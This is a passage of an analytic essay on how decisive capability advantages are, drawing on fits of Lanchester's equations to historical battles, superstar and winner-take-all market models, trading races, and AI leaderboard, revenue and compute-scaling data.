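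Most modern tests use a general version of Lanchester's equations that Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, applied to the German offensive of December 1944:

dA/dt = -b × B^p × A^q

dB/dt = -a × A^p × B^q

The exponent p applies to the size of the side doing the shooting, and q to the size of the side taking the losses. The square law is p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law is p = q = 1. A third case, p = 0 and q = 1, is called the logarithmic law. Under this law, a side's losses depend only on its own size, as they would if most of its soldiers died of disease.

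Dividing one equation by the other, as in the earlier derivation, shows that fighting strength is proportional to quality and to numbers raised to the power

s = 1 + p - q

s is 2 under the square law, 1 under the linear law and 0 under the logarithmic law, where extra troops add nothing to a side's strength. A negative s would mean that extra troops weaken a side. Neither s nor the exponents in Lanchester's own laws are values of m.

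### Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

J. H. Engel published the first test on daily data in 1954, using the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945. American records give losses for each day, but historians know only the Japanese totals at the start (21,500 defenders) and at the end (almost none). Engel derived the two killing rates from these totals and judged by eye that the square law reproduced American troop numbers well.

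Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, refitted the same data and measured each law's fit with R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for. The square law had an R² of 0.994, the logarithmic law 0.94 and the linear law 0.90. When the exponents were free to vary, the best fit was p = 1.05 and q = 0, almost exactly the square law.

This is weaker support than it looks. Troop levels are running totals that change smoothly, so many curves fit them, and the daily Japanese numbers come from the model itself. Stymfal found that a wide range of exponents gave an R² above 0.99. The killing rate per Japanese soldier, which Lanchester assumed to be constant, varied from day to day and tended to fall.

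The choice of law also changes the estimate of the two armies' relative strength. In the square-law fit, each Japanese defender inflicted losses at about five times the rate of each American, so the garrison was as strong as about 49,000 Americans. In the linear-law fit, the two rates are equal, so the garrison was as strong as 21,500 Americans. The Americans landed about 73,000 troops, which made them 1.5 times as strong as the garrison in the square-law fit and 3.4 times as strong in the linear-law fit.

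The Ardennes data cover both sides. Bracken combined men, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one score, counting a tank as 20 men and a gun as 40, and concluded that the linear law fitted best. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign instead of ten days, added air sorties and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. By Stymfal's account, Fricker's best fit had p = 0 and q = 3, which means a side's losses rose with the cube of its own size and did not depend on the enemy's size.

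*Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) compared three ways of counting the forces in the Soviet-German battle of July 1943: all combat units, units in contact with the enemy, and units actually fighting. The table lists the exponents.

| Battle and fit | p | q | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, Stymfal | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Ardennes, Bracken, combat troops | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
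| Ardennes, Bracken, all troops | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Ardennes, Bracken, combat troops, no allowance for attacking | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Ardennes, Fricker | 0 | 3 | -2 |
| Kursk, Dinges, all units | 0.1 | 2.0 | -0.9 |
| Kursk, Dinges, units in contact | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Kursk, Dinges, fighting units | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The last three rows all apply the same fitting method to the Battle of Kursk. Depending on who counts as part of the army, the results imply that extra troops made an army weaker, made it somewhat stronger, or helped even more than Lanchester thought.

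### Why fits to the same battle disagree

Which side is ahead can depend on which units we count. On 12 July, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka, the Soviet side had 33% more combat power than the German side if we count all combat units with Bracken's weights. Among the units that were fighting, the Germans had 17% more. None of the models in the earlier sections allows for a side that is stronger overall but weaker where the fighting takes place, because they assume that everyone knows how much capability each side has brought.

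Force sizes also hardly changed, which makes it hard to tell the models apart. From the second day of the Kursk data to the last, the combined score for all German combat units stayed within a range of about 4%, while German losses varied almost tenfold. When German numbers vary so little, a model in which losses depend on them gives nearly the same predictions as a model in which losses don't. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three basic laws fit well, or consistently better than the others. They also found that many pairs of exponents fit about equally well, and attributed the conflicting Ardennes results to this. Small decisions by the researcher, such as which days to leave out, can therefore change the best-fitting exponents a lot.

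The search method can also miss the best fit. Dinges tried Bracken's method of checking a grid of possible values, which reached an R² of 0.38 on the fighting units. The best killing rates lay outside that grid, and the plain linear law reached 0.62 when its rates could take any value. Fricker's method, regression on the logarithms of the data, reached only 0.57 even with free exponents and weights chosen to improve the fit. That model includes the linear law as a special case, but it scored lower because regression on logarithms minimises a different error from the one that R² measures.

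Adding variables improves the fit but doesn't settle which of Lanchester's laws applies. In *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005) accounted for which side was attacking and when the roles changed. They obtained a better fit for the square law in a campaign for which Bracken had preferred the linear law. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) attributes tank losses separately to enemy tanks and enemy artillery, so it doesn't have to decide how many men a gun is worth. But with about two weeks of usable data, each added parameter leaves less evidence for estimating the others.

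Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, divided the Battle of Kursk into phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal. The R² of all three laws then rose to about 0.8. But Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, point out that a model that ignores force sizes and uses the average losses in each phase also had an R² of 0.8. Once we know what the two armies were trying to do, knowing their sizes on a given day does very little to improve predictions of their losses.

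Hartley and Helmbold found that the square law with constant killing rates also did not fit the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War, and that treating it as three separate battles of about a week each described the data better. In *Lanchester Models and the Battle of Britain*, Johnson and MacKay (2011) compared daily losses with daily sorties. Losses on both sides rose roughly in proportion to the number of German sorties, with little sign that British numbers mattered separately. This is plausible if the attackers decided how much fighting took place each day. The pattern fits the square law for British losses, which should depend on German numbers, but not for German losses, which should depend on British numbers.

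### Bullets and soldiers

Pincombe and colleagues tried a simpler test on the fighting units at Kursk. On days when the Soviets had more troops relative to the Germans, they suffered a larger share of the losses, with a correlation of 0.70 between the troop ratio and the loss ratio. The logarithmic law predicts this pattern, while under the square law a side's share of the losses should fall as its relative troop numbers rise.

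One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavy fighting, just as cities send more fire engines to larger fires. Larger forces can then accompany heavier losses without causing them. If both commanders respond to the same expected threat, their armies also grow and shrink together, which makes it hard to tell which army's size caused the losses. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders balance their forces in this way, but doubt that it explains the whole result, because it would produce false support for the logarithmic law only if losses actually followed some mixture of the other two laws.

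Soviet losses had a correlation of 0.89 with German small-arms fire (in tonnes per day) multiplied by Soviet troop numbers. This is the linear law with bullets in place of German soldiers. But the amount the Germans fired each day was almost unrelated to how many German soldiers were in the battle.

I find this the most informative result from Kursk for the wider question. It suggests that headcounts perform so badly because an army's size sets only an upper limit on what it does on a given day. An actor with many AI agents might similarly have far more capability than it ever uses against one rival.

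### Sixty engagements in Italy

Comparing many battles avoids the problem that force sizes barely change within a single battle. Janice Fain's 1977 study, reprinted in the Dupuy Institute's *Category Lanchester Equations*, covers sixty engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of them two or three days long. Fain asked how the ratio of enemy losses to own losses changed with the ratio of own troops to enemy troops. In the general equations, the first ratio is proportional to the second raised to the power p - q. This exponent is 1 under the square law and 0 under the linear law.

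Fain estimated the exponent at -0.594, which means that a side with twice as many men relative to its enemy lost about 50% more men for each enemy casualty. Willard had earlier found exponents between -0.27 and -0.87 for battles from 1618 to 1905. In terms of s, Fain's figure is about 0.4 and Willard's are between 0.1 and 0.7, so larger armies were stronger, but by much less than even the linear law implies. The force ratio was not a good predictor of who won in either set of battles.

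The result changed when Fain replaced headcounts with combat power scores that allowed for weapons, terrain, weather, defensive positions and, where the record justified it, morale and leadership. The exponent rose to 0.466, which makes s about 1.5, between the linear and square laws. M. Osipov, a Russian contemporary of Lanchester, had proposed the same value for large battles in 1915 after studying historical outcomes. Fain's scores need some caution, because knowing how a battle ended may influence an analyst's rating of an army's morale. Still, the change suggests that an edge matters a good deal more when the measure of capability includes more than headcount.

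### From losses to the odds of winning

To estimate m itself, we need a contest success function and a list of winners. Hwang (2012), in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, constructed a family of functions that includes both the ratio form and the difference form, and estimated it from seventeenth-century European battles and battles of the Second World War. We can write such a family as

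p1/p2 = exp(k × (C1^(1-α) - C2^(1-α)) / (1 - α))

With α = 0 this is the difference form, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the ratio form with m = k. The value of α determines how much one side must add to keep the odds unchanged when the other side adds capability. If one side has twice the other's capability and the weaker side adds one unit, the stronger side must add two units in the ratio form, one in the difference form, and about 1.4 when α is 0.5.

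When the two sides are nearly equal, the function behaves like a ratio form with m = k × C^(1-α). Making both sides ten times larger therefore multiplies m by 10 when α is 0 and by about 3.2 when α is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged when α is 1. When α is 0.5, m grows at the same rate as in the random version of Lanchester's equations. So we need to estimate α to know whether rivals who match a leader's percentage growth still fall behind.

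Any such estimate describes how decisive the counted capability is. Suppose the stronger side always wins a battle, but the analyst knows only the number of troops on each side, not their quality. Differences in quality then look like luck. The next table shows the m the analyst would find, assuming that strength is quality times numbers and that quality is unrelated to numbers.

| Typical difference in quality (one standard deviation) | Apparent m |
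|---|---|
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 4.5 |
| A factor of 2 | 2.6 |
| A factor of 3 | 1.7 |
| A factor of 5 | 1.1 |

Opposing sides can differ greatly in how effective they are for their size. In the best linear-law fit for the fighting units at Kursk, the German side was about 3.5 times as effective as the Soviet side, and in the square-law fit for Iwo Jima, the defenders were about five times as effective as the attackers. Part of this was due to terrain and fortification, not skill. If differences of this size are common, battle outcomes could look nearly proportional to troop numbers even if total capability decided every battle.

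A low apparent m therefore helps protect a weaker actor only as long as nobody can tell in advance who is stronger overall. A leader that can measure quality as well as numbers can pick opponents it is almost certain to beat.

### Disputes between states

The same problem appears on a larger scale in international relations, where the standard measure of relative power is the capability ratio. This is one state's share of the two states' combined capabilities, calculated from population, troops, military spending, energy use and steel production. Kenkel and Carroll (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found this ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, called Dispute Outcome Expectations, which predicted outcomes better.

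The improvement shows that the data contained useful information that the ratio had discarded. A ratio treats a state with many soldiers and little industry as equal to one with few soldiers and much industry, and it treats a pair of small states the same as a pair of large ones whose capabilities are in the same proportion. Kenkel and Carroll's result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of adding up capability than against the view that capability decides disputes. Many disputes also end without a clear winner, and a function that gives only each side's chance of victory cannot represent them.

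### When much stronger states lose

Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, looked at conflicts in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power, measured as armed forces multiplied by population. The stronger side won about 71% of these conflicts between 1800 and 1998, but it won less often over time. The last column gives the highest m in the ratio form that is consistent with each win rate, given a power ratio of at least 10.

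| Period | Stronger side won | Highest m |
|---|---|---|
| 1800-1849 | 88% | 0.9 |
| 1850-1899 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 1900-1949 | 65% | 0.3 |
| 1950-1998 | 45% | below 0 |

Multiplying armed forces by population counts size twice, so a state three times as large on both measures gets nine times the score. If we took the square root of the product instead, each positive value of m would double, and the figure for the earliest period would be above 1. Even so, these values are far below those that Lanchester's equations imply.

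A side with ten times the resources rarely commits ten times the forces to a war. A great power fighting in a distant colony usually has other commitments and can survive a defeat, while its opponent may be fighting for its existence. If m is 2 with respect to the forces each side commits, a side with ten times the resources would win 71% of the time if it committed about 16% as large a share of its resources as the weaker side did. This resembles the paradox of power, in which the poorer side has reason to fight harder.

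Arreguín-Toft himself explains the results by how the two sides' strategies matched. When both sides used the same kind of approach, such as two regular armies meeting in open battle, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When the approaches were opposed, as when a regular army fought guerrillas, the weaker side won 63% of the time. In Lanchester's terms, guerrillas stay hidden, so the larger army cannot use most of its firepower against them. But weak actors with mountains, foreign sanctuaries or popular support are more likely to try guerrilla war, so some of the difference may come from these advantages and not from the strategy.

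Of the three meanings of balance, the record since 1950 supports survival more than stability. Many weaker actors outlasted much stronger opponents, but most did so by making the war not worth continuing, which left the stronger state's capability largely intact.

### Skill in using forces

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many soldiers it has or how advanced their weapons are. By 1918, the armies on the Western Front had learned to survive modern firepower by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups while other units fired to suppress the enemy, and defending in depth with reserves behind the front. Biddle calls this the modern system. Better enemy weapons gain little against an army that masters it, because that army exposes few targets, but every improvement in those weapons does more harm to an army that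 hasn't mastered it.

Two of Biddle's cases had the opposite result from the one that theories based on numbers or technology would have predicted. In March 1918, the German army broke through British lines with hardly any tanks, because its infantry used the new methods and much of the British defence was shallow. In July 1944, British armoured divisions attacking near Caen had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break through their deep defence.

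Critics can reply that skill depends partly on wealth and technology. Training takes money, fuel and time. Reconnaissance drones and precise weapons may also make it harder to hide, which would weaken the methods Biddle's argument depends on. If a richer state also trained better and won, it would be hard to tell how much each advantage contributed. The two cases only partly answer this objection, because they show that numbers and equipment were insufficient in particular battles but don't show that they matter less in general.

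If capability includes everything that raises an actor's chance of winning, Biddle's argument is about what capability consists of and doesn't settle how decisive it is. It does suggest that two armies with the same weapons can differ greatly in capability, and Biddle expects the gap to widen as the weapons improve. The same may be true of companies or governments that have the same AI tools but differ in how well they organise their use.

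### The contests nobody fights

All these records also include only the contests that took place. A state that is sure to lose usually gives way before fighting starts, so wars tend to occur when both sides think they have a chance. This makes capability look less decisive in the records than it is.

Suppose that m is 4 and one state has twice as many troops as each of two rivals. The first rival's troops are as effective as the larger state's, so the odds are 16 to 1 in the larger state's favor and the rival concedes without a fight. The second rival's troops are 1.8 times as effective, which reduces the larger state's edge to 1.11 and its chance of winning to 60%, so this rival fights. A historian who counts only troops then sees that an edge of 2 gave a 60% chance of winning, and infers an m of about 0.6. This is below the dividing line of 1, although the true value is well above it and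 the war was recorded accurately.

Data on disputes reduce this problem because they include threats and shows of force, so they capture a state that backs down after a threat. They still leave out a state that gives way before anyone threatens it. These missing concessions could be large, since in Fearon's model of territorial bargaining one state can lose everything through concessions without any war.

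Other sources of error can work in the opposite direction from selection. If larger armies also tend to be better trained, the estimated effect of troop numbers will include some of the effect of training, and numbers will look more decisive than they are. The size of each error depends on how well the two sides could judge their chances beforehand, which historical records rarely show. A better test would follow pairs of rivals from before any dispute began, record what each believed about its chances, and count concessions as well as victories.

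## Winner-take-all markets: models and records

Markets leave better records than wars because suppliers compete every day, seldom refuse a contest they expect to lose, and can usually try again after losing a sale. A supplier can also dominate without destroying its rivals, since a slightly better product can be enough to capture most of the revenue. Economists have explained this by the cost of copying, by prizes that go to the highest rank, and by products that improve as more people use them.

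### Why slightly better sellers earn much more

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen argues that two conditions together let a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. The first is imperfect substitution, meaning that more of a mediocre performance can't fully replace a better one. The second is cheap copying, which lets one performer serve a huge audience.

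In Rosen's model, buyers spend time as well as money. Suppose every buyer values an hour with one performer at 100, an hour with a better performer at 110, and an hour of their time at 80. Buyers will pay up to 20 for an hour with the first performer and 30 for an hour with the second, so a 10% edge in quality brings a 50% higher price. Six more minutes with the weaker performer would supply the missing 10, but would also use time that buyers value at 8.

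The better performer can also sell more. Each seller adds customers until serving one more costs as much as that customer pays. If this cost rises in proportion to the number served, the better performer sells 1.5 times as much at 1.5 times the price, for 2.25 times the revenue. If copying is cheaper, so that the cost rises only with the fourth root of the number served, the better performer sells five times as much and earns 7.6 times the revenue.

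The table shows the better performer's share of the two sellers' combined revenue. The number in brackets is the decisiveness m that would produce the same split in the ratio form.

| Cost of serving one more customer | Share if buyers' time is free | Share if an hour costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers have the same fixed number of seats | 52% (m = 1) | 60% (m = 4) |
| Cost rises in proportion to the number served | 55% (m = 2) | 69% (m = 9) |
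| Cost rises with the fourth root of the number served | 62% (m = 5) | 88% (m = 21) |

Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that Rosen's model does not require imperfect substitutes, because more talented people earn disproportionately more simply by producing more. The middle column supports this, since copying alone pushes the leader's share of revenue above its 52% share of quality. But the effect is modest unless buyers also prefer one good hour to a slightly longer mediocre one.

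If copying costs nothing, the better performer can serve everyone, but the weaker one will cut its price to almost zero to keep its customers. Buyers would gain 20 each from the weaker product at that price, so the better performer can charge no more than 10. The better performer takes all the revenue, so proportionality fails completely, but buyers, who have no ownership stake in either product, keep two thirds of the value.

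Rosen's result depends on buyers who can recognise quality and broadly agree about it. It also depends on the leader being able to serve more customers, a condition that AI services only partly meet. A company can copy a model at almost no cost, but every answer uses computing power, so a supplier that runs short of chips is closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

### Reward by rank

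In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), Robert Frank and Philip Cook describe markets that reward relative performance. In the purest case, only rank counts, so a runner who wins by a hundredth of a second gets the same gold medal as one who wins by a full second. In Rosen's model, the size of the lead matters. If the better performer's edge falls from 10% to 5%, the 88% share in the table falls to 75%, whereas a prize for first place would stay the same.

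This requires an indivisible prize and a reliable way to rank the contestants. If judges often make mistakes, the best contestant sometimes loses, and m is lower than the prize structure suggests.

Frank and Cook worry about waste as well as inequality. Suppose a contest has a prize of 100 and anyone who stays out earns 10 in another job. If the contestants are equally good, people keep entering until there are ten of them, each with an expected prize of 10. Together they produce 100. If one had entered and the other nine had worked elsewhere, the total would have been 190, assuming that competition doesn't improve the winner's performance. Frank and Cook argue that people also overestimate their chances, which makes the overcrowding worse. In the laboratory, however, winner-take-all prizes discouraged weaker players from entering. The results may differ because of whether people know their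 own ability before deciding whether to enter.

### Races on the stock exchange

Traders on stock exchanges compete in races whose rewards depend almost entirely on rank. When news changes the value of a share, offers at the old price remain on the exchange for a moment. The first trader to respond can profit from them, so the traders who made the offers race to cancel them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using message records from the London Stock Exchange. These records include the failed messages that ordinary trading data leave out, so they can be used to identify who lost each race as well as who won. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

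The shares of a typical company among Britain's 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and the races accounted for 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

We can roughly compare this margin with the edges in earlier sections by dividing it by the total response time. A change in futures prices in Chicago can start a race in London, and light needs at least 21 thousandths of a second to travel between the two cities. The usual winning margin is therefore less than 0.05% of the travel time. Random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order of arrival in only about 4% of races, so the message that arrived first won about 24 times as often as the next one. In the ratio form, 24-to-1 odds with so small an edge require an m of about 9,000. If the news started close to the exchange and the whole response took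 only 100 millionths of a second, m would still be about 44.

Even so, no firm wins nearly all the races.

| Firms | Share of race wins | Share of race losses |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | 55% | 66% |
| Next three | 27% | 21% |
| All others | 18% | 13% |

The top three firms have a larger share of the losses than of the wins, so they dominate by entering many races rather than by winning an unusually high proportion of them. The other firms may do better per race only because they enter when they expect to be fast, so the table doesn't show that they are as capable as the top three. It does show that the outcome of a race can depend very sharply on arrival time but much less on a firm's equipment, if the firm that arrives first changes from race to race.

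Many small prizes can also keep shares close to proportional, even when every race has a single winner. An average race is worth about £2, and the winner of one race takes nothing from the winner of the next. Suppose that two firms race 50,000 times a day and one of them has a 51% chance of winning each race. It will almost certainly win more races than its rival that day, but it will get only about 51% of the money. In a series of battles where the whole prize went to whoever won more of them, it would almost certainly get everything.

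Cost limits entry. The firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables, special hardware, skilled staff and space next to the exchanges. In the theory that Aquilina and colleagues build on, fast firms with the same technology each win an equal share of the prizes. If the prizes total £60 million a year and staying fast costs each firm £10 million, six firms can break even, and a seventh would push them all into loss. If the cost doubles while the prizes stay the same, only three can remain. Competition among the remaining firms can be fierce without making it easier for others to enter.

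Slower traders survive, but they lose money in the races. Firms outside the top six post 58% of the outdated offers that race winners trade against, but make only 20% of the winning trades. In one version of the theory, slow traders lose every such race and break even by offering worse prices the rest of the time, which passes the cost on to investors. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this cost at about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. This adds up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

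The exchange's rules make the races this decisive, because its computers process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. An exchange could instead collect orders for a short interval and run an auction among them, so arriving a millionth of a second earlier would rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this change would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. When someone controls the rules of a contest, lowering m may be easier than making the contestants more equal.

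### Products that improve as more people use them

In the trading races, winning one race does not make the next one easier. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies markets in which early success makes later success easier, because each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railways, which gain more from a particular track width if the lines they connect to use the same width.

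In a simple version of Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between products A and B. Half of them value A at 11 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 9 and B at 10. On average A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, so A has an edge of 1.11 to 1. Each past sale of a product adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers.

At first, everyone buys the product they prefer, and either product may get ahead by luck. Once A is 11 sales ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and A makes every sale from then on. B needs to be 31 sales ahead to win over the buyers who prefer A. The better product, A, takes the market 74% of the time, as it would in a single contest with m of about 10. It usually takes a few hundred sales for one product to take the market.

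If each sale added a tenth as much to a product's value, A would still win about 75% of the time, but the market would take about 30,000 sales to settle. Capping this feedback matters more than weakening it. If past sales could never add more than 1 to a product's value, no buyers would abandon their original preference, and each product would keep half the buyers.

Lock-in therefore requires benefits from adoption that keep growing until they outweigh differences in taste, and buyers who can't easily switch or use both products. In his 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur had already shown that lock-in can be inefficient even if every buyer chooses rationally, and that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which product wins. His 1989 article adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo lock-in, and that people's expectations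 about what others will choose can make it more likely. The economist Alfred Marshall had suspected something similar in 1890, writing that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

Arthur's model is the most worrying for stability of those in this section, because a rival that improves its product by 10% might also have to overcome years of accumulated adoption to win back its customers. In Rosen's model, the same improvement can win them back immediately.

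### Who leads in AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable AI models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for 100 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, however, eight of the 17 new leaders replaced a model from the same company, so the lead passed between companies only nine times, always among the same three.

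| Company | Models that took the lead | Share of days in the lead, 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 15% |
| Google | 2 | 5% |

A company typically kept the lead for about 11 weeks, though OpenAI kept it for roughly six months or more on three occasions. Some of the changes in the lead are too small to be certain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the last model in the table, was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model in the September data but 0.3 points behind it in an earlier edition of the index. Both margins are well within the index's uncertainty.

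The size of the gaps matters more for stability than the number of changes. The next table compares each company's best model at four dates, again using the September data.

| Date | Leader's margin over the second company | Leader's margin over the fifth company |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 5.1 points | 9.3 points |
| End of 2024 | 7.5 points | 11.6 points |
| End of 2025 | 2.0 points | 8.6 points |
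| 1 September 2026 | 0.8 points | 6.1 points |

Both gaps grew during 2024 and have shrunk since. Epoch's leading scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the fifth company was about five months behind in September 2026. These points don't measure the edge as a ratio, which depends on how often a higher-scoring model beats a lower-scoring one.

The companies in the top five also changed. The French company Mistral was third at the end of 2023, about 8 points behind the leader. By September 2026 its best model on the index was 20 points behind. It was still in business but was no longer competing for the lead. The gap between first and fifth can therefore be narrow even as other companies fall further behind.

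### How fast capability spreads

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most direct form of diffusion in AI. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, with a gap of 8 points on the index. The lag depends somewhat on how we measure it. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in April 2026, scored between the closed models that led the index in October and November 2025, which suggests a lag of five to six months.

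The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If open-weight models stay four months behind while the rate of progress doubles, the gap in points doubles too.

Followers seem to need far less computing power than leaders did to reach the same level of capability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. By Epoch's estimates, it took about a seventh of the training compute, though Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. This falling compute requirement helps followers survive, but it doesn't help them take the lead, because the leader has moved past that level by the time they reach it.

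A free model that is a few months old is like the weaker performer in Rosen's example, who charges almost nothing. The leader can still attract most customers, but it can't charge much more than what its improvement is worth to them plus what they would spend running the free model themselves.

### Revenue

The revenue of the largest AI companies is harder to measure than the capability of their models. The available figures are unaudited run rates, which project a recent period's revenue over a whole year, and several come from unnamed sources. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion at the end of July. The same month, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was above $40 billion. By the end of September, Axios was reporting almost $70 billion for OpenAI, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue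 nears $70B* (2026).

On these figures, Anthropic had the higher revenue in the summer, and OpenAI may have caught up by the autumn. An increase from $40 billion to $70 billion in about seven weeks would be unusually fast even for this industry, so the reports may not be counting the same kinds of revenue. Even so, they are evidence against the most extreme version of the superstar model, because two companies with nearly equal scores each had tens of billions of dollars in annualized revenue. Limited computing power, differences in taste and customers who use several suppliers could all explain why neither took the whole market. We can't tell from the run rates how much revenue is left for smaller suppliers, where the effects of a winner-take-all market would appear first.

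Frequent changes at the top of the index also do not rule out the kind of lock-in Arthur described. A company whose software depends on one supplier's model may keep using that model after another takes the lead. To test for lock-in, we would need to know how often customers switch when the ranking changes.

### Balance among how many?

On the optimistic reading, these records show a balanced market. Leaders rarely stay ahead for long, the gaps have narrowed since 2024, and anyone can download a model that would have been the best in the world half a year earlier. If compounding were already strong, we would expect the company that led 80% of the time to have pulled further ahead. Instead it had lost its lead by June 2026, although slow compounding might take more than two years to show.

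On a pessimistic reading, the market is balanced only among the few companies that can afford to compete. Three companies have led since February 2024, all American. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The trading races show that intense rivalry can coexist with this kind of concentration.

The records fit the pessimistic reading better on who can lead, and the optimistic reading better on how far behind everyone else is. Which of these matters depends on the contest. For translating documents or answering customers' questions, a four-month-old model is nearly as useful as the newest one. In a race to patent a drug or find a flaw in a widely used program, the same four-month lead may let the leader finish before its rivals have access to a model that can do the work.

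### Market share and the power to coerce

In the conquest model, the winner of a fight takes everything the loser owned. When one supplier wins nearly all of a market, even a rival that loses every sale keeps its buildings, staff and patents, at least for as long as it can pay for them, and customers can still refuse what the winner offers.

A supplier's power to coerce a customer depends on what the customer would lose by leaving. Market share is a poor measure of this power. In Rosen's example with free copying, the better performer has the whole market, but a customer who is turned away loses at most 10, because the weaker performer is available for almost nothing. With no other performer, the same customer could lose up to 30. A supplier with a fifth of the market could have far more power over a hospital that would need a year to replace its software than the performer has in either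 case. Open-weight models limit this power even if few people use them, provided that customers could switch to them quickly.

A company can still turn revenue into coercive power indirectly, by paying for lobbying, for exclusive contracts that leave rivals without chips, or for a more capable next model. Governments have some protection because they can tax, regulate or break up a company whatever its market share, but this protection weakens if they come to depend on that company for defence.

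A company might also gain coercive power from a capability it never sells. A model that could break into other people's computers would be dangerous in its owner's hands even if it brought in no revenue. Epoch's index dates each model's lead from its release, so a company could be well ahead in private while the public ranking showed a close race.

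## Measurements of AI systems in contests and long tasks

A benchmark index can show which AI model is ahead, but not how often it would beat a rival. Games between programs show this, and because researchers know how much compute went into each program, they can estimate decisiveness directly. These measurements test proportionality within a single contest, not survival or stability.

### Elo ratings as a contest success function

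Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, and public leaderboards rate chatbots in a similar way, from people's choices between two answers. If two players have ratings r1 and r2, player 1's expected score is

E1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((r2 - r1)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is Hirshleifer's difference form with k = 0.0058, so only the gap between the ratings matters. A gap of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%, a gap of 200 gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%, for beginners and champions alike.

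The same formula is also a ratio form, as Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain. Each rating corresponds to an underlying strength G, with r = 400 × log10(G). Substituting this into the formula gives

E1 = G1 / (G1 + G2)

which has m = 1. But this value is true by definition, because nobody can measure a player's strength except through the player's results. It tells us nothing about how decisive chess is.

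For a real estimate of m, we have to measure capability by something we can count before the game, such as compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds c rating points, strength is proportional to compute raised to the exponent c/400, and that exponent is m. Equivalently, m is the number of points gained per doubling of compute, divided by about 120. A program that gained 60 points from each doubling would have an m of about 0.5, and with twice its rival's compute it would have an expected score of 59%.

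Draws can make a contest look less decisive than it is. A player could score 64% with 39 wins, 50 draws and 11 losses in a hundred games. If the players replayed every draw until somebody won, the stronger player would win 78% of the time.

### Compute and skill in board games

Jones (2021, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*) made an early estimate of how playing strength grows with training compute, using Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, and had saved versions of them play about 700 million games. Among the best players at each level of training compute, a tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points until play was close to perfect.

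Jones sums this up by saying that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two games in three, which would mean m = 1. The measured slope is a little steeper, with m = 500/400 = 1.25. At that slope, a player with twice the compute wins 70% of games, and one with about 1.7 times the compute wins two in three.

Jones compared Hex, based on the rounded figure, with a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. This model has m = 1 for the same reason as the patent race with independent trials. Jones acknowledges that the resemblance may be a coincidence, and the steeper slope is another reason for caution.

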